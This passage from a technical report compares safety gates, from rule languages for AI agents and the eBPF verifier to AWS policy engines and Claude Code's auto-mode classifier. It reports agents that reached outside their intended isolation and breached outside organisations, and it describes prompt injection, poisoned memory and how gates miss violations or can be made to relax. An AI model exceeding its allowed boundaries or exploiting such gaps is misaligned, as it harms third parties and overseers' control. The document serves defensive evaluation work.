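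A gate may also need to keep a record of its refusals. Ray calculated the effect of doing so in a small model where an agent tries again after a refusal. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score and 2% if the first had a low one. With the risk of a miss limited to 5% per run, the best gate that stored the first score averaged 0.55 false blocks per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and the step number.

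### Systems that enforce explicit rules

Some designers try to keep the fallible judge out of the final decision. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which a rule consists of an event, a test and a response. One rule applies before a money transfer and requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is not a family member.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a request in ordinary language into a Python function that accepts or rejects actions. The model also writes conditions that the function must satisfy. A program verifier then tries to prove that it does, and the model revises its work if the proof fails.

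*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of rules that permit or forbid tool calls, and refuses any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver checks whether each change would permit any call that the old list refuses. Changes that permit no such call take effect automatically. Others need approval from a person or from a rule that the user has set.

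CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, controls how data flows through an agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL follows the Dual LLM pattern. One language model plans the work from the user's request without seeing outside data, while another reads that data but cannot call tools.

| System | What it guarantees | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The response comes before the action whenever the event occurs and the test is true | The rules, the tests and the detection of events |
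| VeriGuard | The function satisfies its written conditions | The conditions, and the data that a language model extracts for the function at run time |
| Progent | Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink | The first list, every approval, and complete mediation of the agent's effects |
| CaMeL | Outside data cannot change the plan | The user's request, and the rules for what data may reach each tool |

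VeriGuard can therefore still allow a forbidden payment even when its proof is correct. Suppose the verifier proves that the function rejects every amount above 500. If the language model reads a proposed payment of 1,000 as 100, the function accepts it. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a user has to check whether the written conditions express the original request.

### Measured safety and lost work

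A safeguard that enforces its rules exactly can still miss hazards that the rules leave out. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code and all hazardous actions by household robots. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the robot rules instead, they caught 71% of the hazards, and 96% of their alarms were correct. Its rules for self-driving cars prevented illegal driving in five of eight scenarios.

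Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injections, false entries in an agent's memory and hidden triggers. In the table, "tasks" means the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, averaged over four types of attack.

| Agent's model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, VeriGuard | Tasks, no attack | Tasks under attack, VeriGuard |
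|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0% | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 0% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard stopped every attack with all four models, but so did a simpler gate that used a language model to judge directly, from the same information, whether the action complied. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before the formal verification step. The results are therefore not evidence that the formal proofs stopped the attacks.

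VeriGuard's advantage over the simpler gate was that the agent completed more of its tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, it completed 85.1% with VeriGuard and 68.3% with the simpler gate. Miculicich and colleagues also varied how VeriGuard responds to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the results depended heavily on the response.

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
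|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

Ending the task gives perfect safety in the same way as a gate that refuses everything. Asking for a new plan preserves most of the work, but does not by itself stop the agent from carrying out the unsafe action. Blocking the action and asking for a new plan works better than blocking alone because the agent is told why its plan failed and can find another way to finish.

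When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success stayed close to its level without a defence. But these experiments automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Progent guarantees that permissions only shrink between approvals, which gives no protection when every expansion is approved, so the figures mainly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies.

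In other settings, attack success on AgentDojo varied with the approvals. It was 2.5% with the first policy and no later changes, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so most needed no review.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. The solver detects such a change, but the approver still has to refuse it. Progent also does not check the text the agent writes to its user, and it cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that steers the agent towards a particular seller's product.

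Shi and colleagues also tested agents based on other models. Without any defence, only 6.8% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. The starting rate depends heavily on the model. It was 39.9% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the small Qwen agent in Ray's experiment. Because the starting rates differ and Ray's experiment also used a different mix of episodes, we cannot rank the defences by their final attack rates.

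*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in task success. Those defences remove unneeded tools, mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after that text. CaMeL requires changes inside the agent, whereas Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools.

An assistant that keeps outside data from changing its plan can still act on false data. If the user asks it to pay the amount on an invoice, a forged invoice can raise the payment from 50 to 600 without changing the plan. Only a separate rule, such as the daily cap, would stop the payment.

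## Gates in everyday use

Gates in everyday use must handle programs and requests that nobody selected for a test. Their limits, bug reports and published error rates show which property, soundness or totality, each gate lacks.

### How the eBPF verifier checks a program

eBPF lets people add small programs to the kernel of the Linux operating system, for example to filter network traffic. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a faulty one could damage the whole machine. Before loading a program, the kernel runs a gate called the verifier, which accepts the program only if it can show that the program uses memory safely and always ends. A filter that drops the wrong packets can still pass.

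According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier follows the paths through a program and simulates each instruction on ranges of values. For each register, which holds one number, it records the smallest and largest possible values and which bits have known values. At a branch, it narrows the range separately for each outcome.

Suppose a program reads one byte and uses it as a position in a table with nine entries, numbered 0 to 8.

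| What the program has done | Possible values | May it read the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the byte | 0 to 255 | no |
| Found that the byte is greater than 8 | 9 to 255 | no |
| Found that the byte is not greater than 8 | 0 to 8 | yes |

The verifier's acceptances are sound only if each range contains every value its register can hold. A range may also contain values that never occur, which preserves soundness but can lead the verifier to reject a safe program.

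A program with twenty independent yes-or-no branches has more than a million paths. The verifier saves work by skipping the rest of a path when it has already accepted the same instruction with ranges at least as wide.

### The limits that make the verifier total

The eBPF verifier originally refused every program with a loop. Since Linux 5.3, it has accepted loops with a bounded number of repetitions, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

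The verifier also stops after exploring one million instructions, a limit given in the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, and rejects any program it has not finished checking by then. For example, a loop of 10 instructions repeated 150,000 times takes 1.5 million steps to simulate. Unless the verifier can skip some of those steps, it rejects the program, even if the program is safe and always ends.

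The kernel change *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size* describes how, under an earlier, lower limit, adding debugging statements sometimes made the verifier accept a program, while removing code made the verifier reject it. Some applications tried to load a program, reduced its size if that failed, and tried again. The Linux kernel documentation still states that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

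### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

The verifier can also refuse a short program because it does not track how two numbers are related. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program writes two records into an 800-byte area of memory. The first record takes *n* bytes, so the second starts at byte *n* and may take up to 800 − *n* bytes. It always ends by byte 800, because

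*n* + (800 − *n*) = 800.

The verifier stores the start and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. Adding them gives an end anywhere from 0 to 1,600, so the verifier refuses the program.

A compiler can also cause a refusal. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct two-line program that the verifier refuses because of how the compiler translated it. The error message reports an invalid memory access, but the source code has no fault, and the verifier only failed to prove that the access was valid. The message also names the instruction where verification stopped, although the verifier may have lost the necessary information much earlier.

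Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed using proof-carrying code only when the ordinary analysis fails. The kernel writes a formula for the case in which the program would break the rule, software outside the kernel proves that this case is impossible, and the kernel checks the proof. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

Adding a proof checker makes the verifier more complete, but the checker becomes part of the trusted base. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proposed checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its rules were unsound, and it accepted some proof steps without checking them. They showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept unsafe programs.

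Keel, the replacement checker, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible to satisfy. Its running time and memory use have also been proved to grow at most linearly with the input. In tests on 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted every one that the old checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. Keel's proof does not cover the construction of the formula, which the kernel still has to get right.

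### How sound the verifier is

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes an automated check of the verifier's range calculations in 16 kernel versions. The check found 27 previously unknown bugs, which kernel developers have since fixed. *Finding correctness bugs in eBPF verifier* (2024) generated programs that passed the verifier and then looked for errors as they ran. This exposed 11 vulnerabilities in eBPF, including six critical bugs in the verifier. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found other verifier bugs, two of which could let a local user gain extra privileges.

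In 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* reported that nobody had used formal methods to examine the verifier's soundness comprehensively. This is difficult partly because the code changes substantially with every kernel release. Researchers have instead proved parts of the verifier correct. For example, *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) gives a machine-checked treatment of how the verifier multiplies partly known numbers, and Linux adopted the paper's new multiplication method in version 6.18.

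*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that the verifier's calculations for arithmetic and branches now have soundness proofs up to a test release of Linux 7.1. But these proofs did not detect another fault, which caused false refusals for over three years.

Suppose the verifier has recorded bits that fix a register's value at exactly 15, but a range of 0 to 15 for the same register. The program then tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it explored the impossible "yes" path and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining this range with the known bits produced a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier then discarded everything it had recorded about the register and continued along the path. It could reject the program because of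 code that would never run, or use up its million steps there.

The proofs missed this because they require the new range to contain every real value that meets the branch's condition. An impossible path has no such values, so any range satisfies the requirement. The empty list of documents in Moon and Varshney's test passed verification for the same reason.

Vishwanathan and colleagues propose checking whether the verifier's records have any value in common, and abandoning the path if they do not. Comparing the ends of the ranges is not enough. For example, a four-bit number whose middle bits are 1 and 0 can be 4, 5, 12 or 13. These values fall on both sides of the range 7 to 9, but none lies within it.

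The check uses a function next(*S*, *L*), which gives the smallest value in the set *S* that is greater than *L*. A range from *L* to *U* contains a value from *S* exactly when

*L* is in *S*, or next(*S*, *L*) ≤ *U*.

In the example, 7 is not in the set and the next value, 12, exceeds 9, so the path is impossible. Vishwanathan and colleagues found a way to compute this function for bit patterns without a search and proved it correct. Linux has adopted the function. In their tests, the full check added 1.48% to the work of verification on average.

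False refusals can do serious harm when other systems depend on the refused programs. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage in which valid networking programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost connectivity.

### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum is a network of computers that run shared programs called contracts. Many computers repeat each run to agree on the result, so a program that never ended would hold them all up.

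Ethereum prevents programs from running forever by charging for computation in units called gas. Whoever starts a run sets a limit on the gas it may use. Every instruction that lets the program continue costs some gas, so every run ends. If the gas runs out first, the network undoes the run's changes but keeps the fee.

Starting a simple Ethereum transaction uses 21,000 gas. With a limit of 100,000 gas, a loop that uses 50 gas per iteration can run at most 1,580 times, so nobody has to predict whether it would have ended on its own. Pérez-Acle's theorem about time limits shows that an always-correct prediction could take about as long as the run itself.

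Ethereum can safely stop a program partway through because it can undo the program's changes to its own records. A payment assistant that ran out of time halfway through a list of bank transfers could not recall the ones it had already sent.

The gas limit guarantees that a run ends, but not that its result is desirable. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, and withdrew about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The transactions ended within their gas limits. Most of the network later agreed to reverse the loss by changing the records.

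The limit can also block a legitimate result. If a contract pays everyone on a list in a single run, the list can become too long to process within the largest permitted limit. The contract then pays nobody, because the network undoes the whole run each time.

### Policy engines for agents

AWS sells a Cedar-based gate for agents' tool calls. The gate became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools sends each call to a policy engine, which runs outside the agent's code. The customer's gateway settings determine what happens to the call.

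| Setup | What happens to a call |
|---|---|
| No policy engine | The gateway adds no policy check |
| Engine enforcing, no policy matches | It refuses the call |
| Engine enforcing, a permit policy matches and no forbid policy does | It allows the call |
| Engine in log-only mode | It records the verdict but does not enforce it |

Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns that an agent can call any tool on a gateway that has no policy engine. Log-only mode, which AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends for testing policies, also does not block calls. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reports a hands-on test in which the ordinary logs looked the same whether the engine's verdict was allow or deny. The verdicts are in separate traces, so someone who checks only the ordinary logs would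 not see which calls the engine would have refused.

When the engine is enforcing, it refuses calls by default. But Cedar ignores any policy that ends in an error, so an error in a forbid policy can let a call through, as in the overflow example.

The main risk is that the written policy does not match its author's intent. One example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process a refund only if the amount is below 500. The policy would allow ten refunds of 499 in a row, because it applies to each refund separately.

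AWS says enforcement covers all tool traffic that passes through the gateway. An agent that can also reach a tool directly can use it without a check.

### Permission prompts and classifiers in coding agents

Coding agents write and run software on their users' computers. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. This made the user the gate, so requests were answered only when the user was present, and the gate worked only if the user read them.

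Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one request per session to run a clearly dangerous command. They refused it only 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

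In August 2026, Anthropic made a different gate, auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this gate allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project without further checks. It also allows actions that match the user's own rules, but it ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any program. A language-model classifier judges the remaining actions.

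The classifier works in two stages. A quick stage is biased towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks only what the quick stage flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on calls from its own employees and on generated attempts to leak data.

| Measure | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
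| Misses, 1,000 generated data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the slower stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because frequent interruptions encourage users to turn permission checks off. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, but it also removes useful information. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user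 never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or stops if it is running without a user.

### How far the published error rates apply

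Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. These commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where the user's consent is unclear.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent study by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (19.8%). A language model labelled the actions, with some human verification.

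The difference between 17% and 81% again shows how strongly an error rate depends on the actions tested. The study used an earlier version of auto mode, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since its first tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, supplied synthetic attacks for this work. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

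Another test that Anthropic commissioned used 72 hidden-instruction attacks, each repeated 10 times. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Agent | With few or no permission checks | With an automatic gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three recent models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attacks succeeded with Claude Code's gate on, but this is little evidence that the gate works, because almost none succeeded without it. The Codex results are clearer evidence that an automatic gate can help, although OpenAI released a new version of its gate after the test.

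### Agents that reached outside systems

A gate's error rates apply only to actions that pass through it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face that Kang and Kim discuss. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

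In both cases, the agents had effects outside the boundary the laboratory intended. Complete mediation had failed, so a more accurate judge at that boundary would not have been enough. The incidents do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the tests involved attacking computer systems and some agents were unreleased models.

### Which property gives way

Each gate in the table is judged against its own standard. The standard for the eBPF verifier is memory safety and termination. For gas, it is finishing within the limit. For AWS's engine, it is the written policy, and for coding agents, it is what the user authorised.

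| Gate | Accept-sound? | Complete? | Total? | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | Intended, but proofs cover only part of it | No | Yes, because it refuses at its limit | Bugs admitted unsafe programs; valid networking programs failed to load |
| Ethereum's gas limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the gas runs out | Unwanted results; contracts that outgrow the limit |
| AWS's policy engine | Yes, if the running code matches Cedar's proven model | Yes, on the same condition | Policy evaluation always ends | Forbid policies that end in errors; setups that do not enforce |
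| Claude Code's auto mode | No, 17% misses on 52 real actions | No, 0.4% false blocks on real calls | Not always, because it may wait for a user | Mistakes about consent |
| Permission prompts | No, testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands | Depends on the user | No, because someone must answer | Habitual approval |

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people notice wrong refusals sooner than wrong acceptances, so records of everyday use make completeness look worse than soundness. *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) describes the eBPF verifier's wrong acceptances as typically silent.

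Even serious misses can take time to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July dated back to April.

Developers can estimate how often a gate misses violations by planting some, as Anthropic did with its testers, but this measures only the kinds of violation they think to plant. Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. It examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so neither figure includes harm those systems missed.
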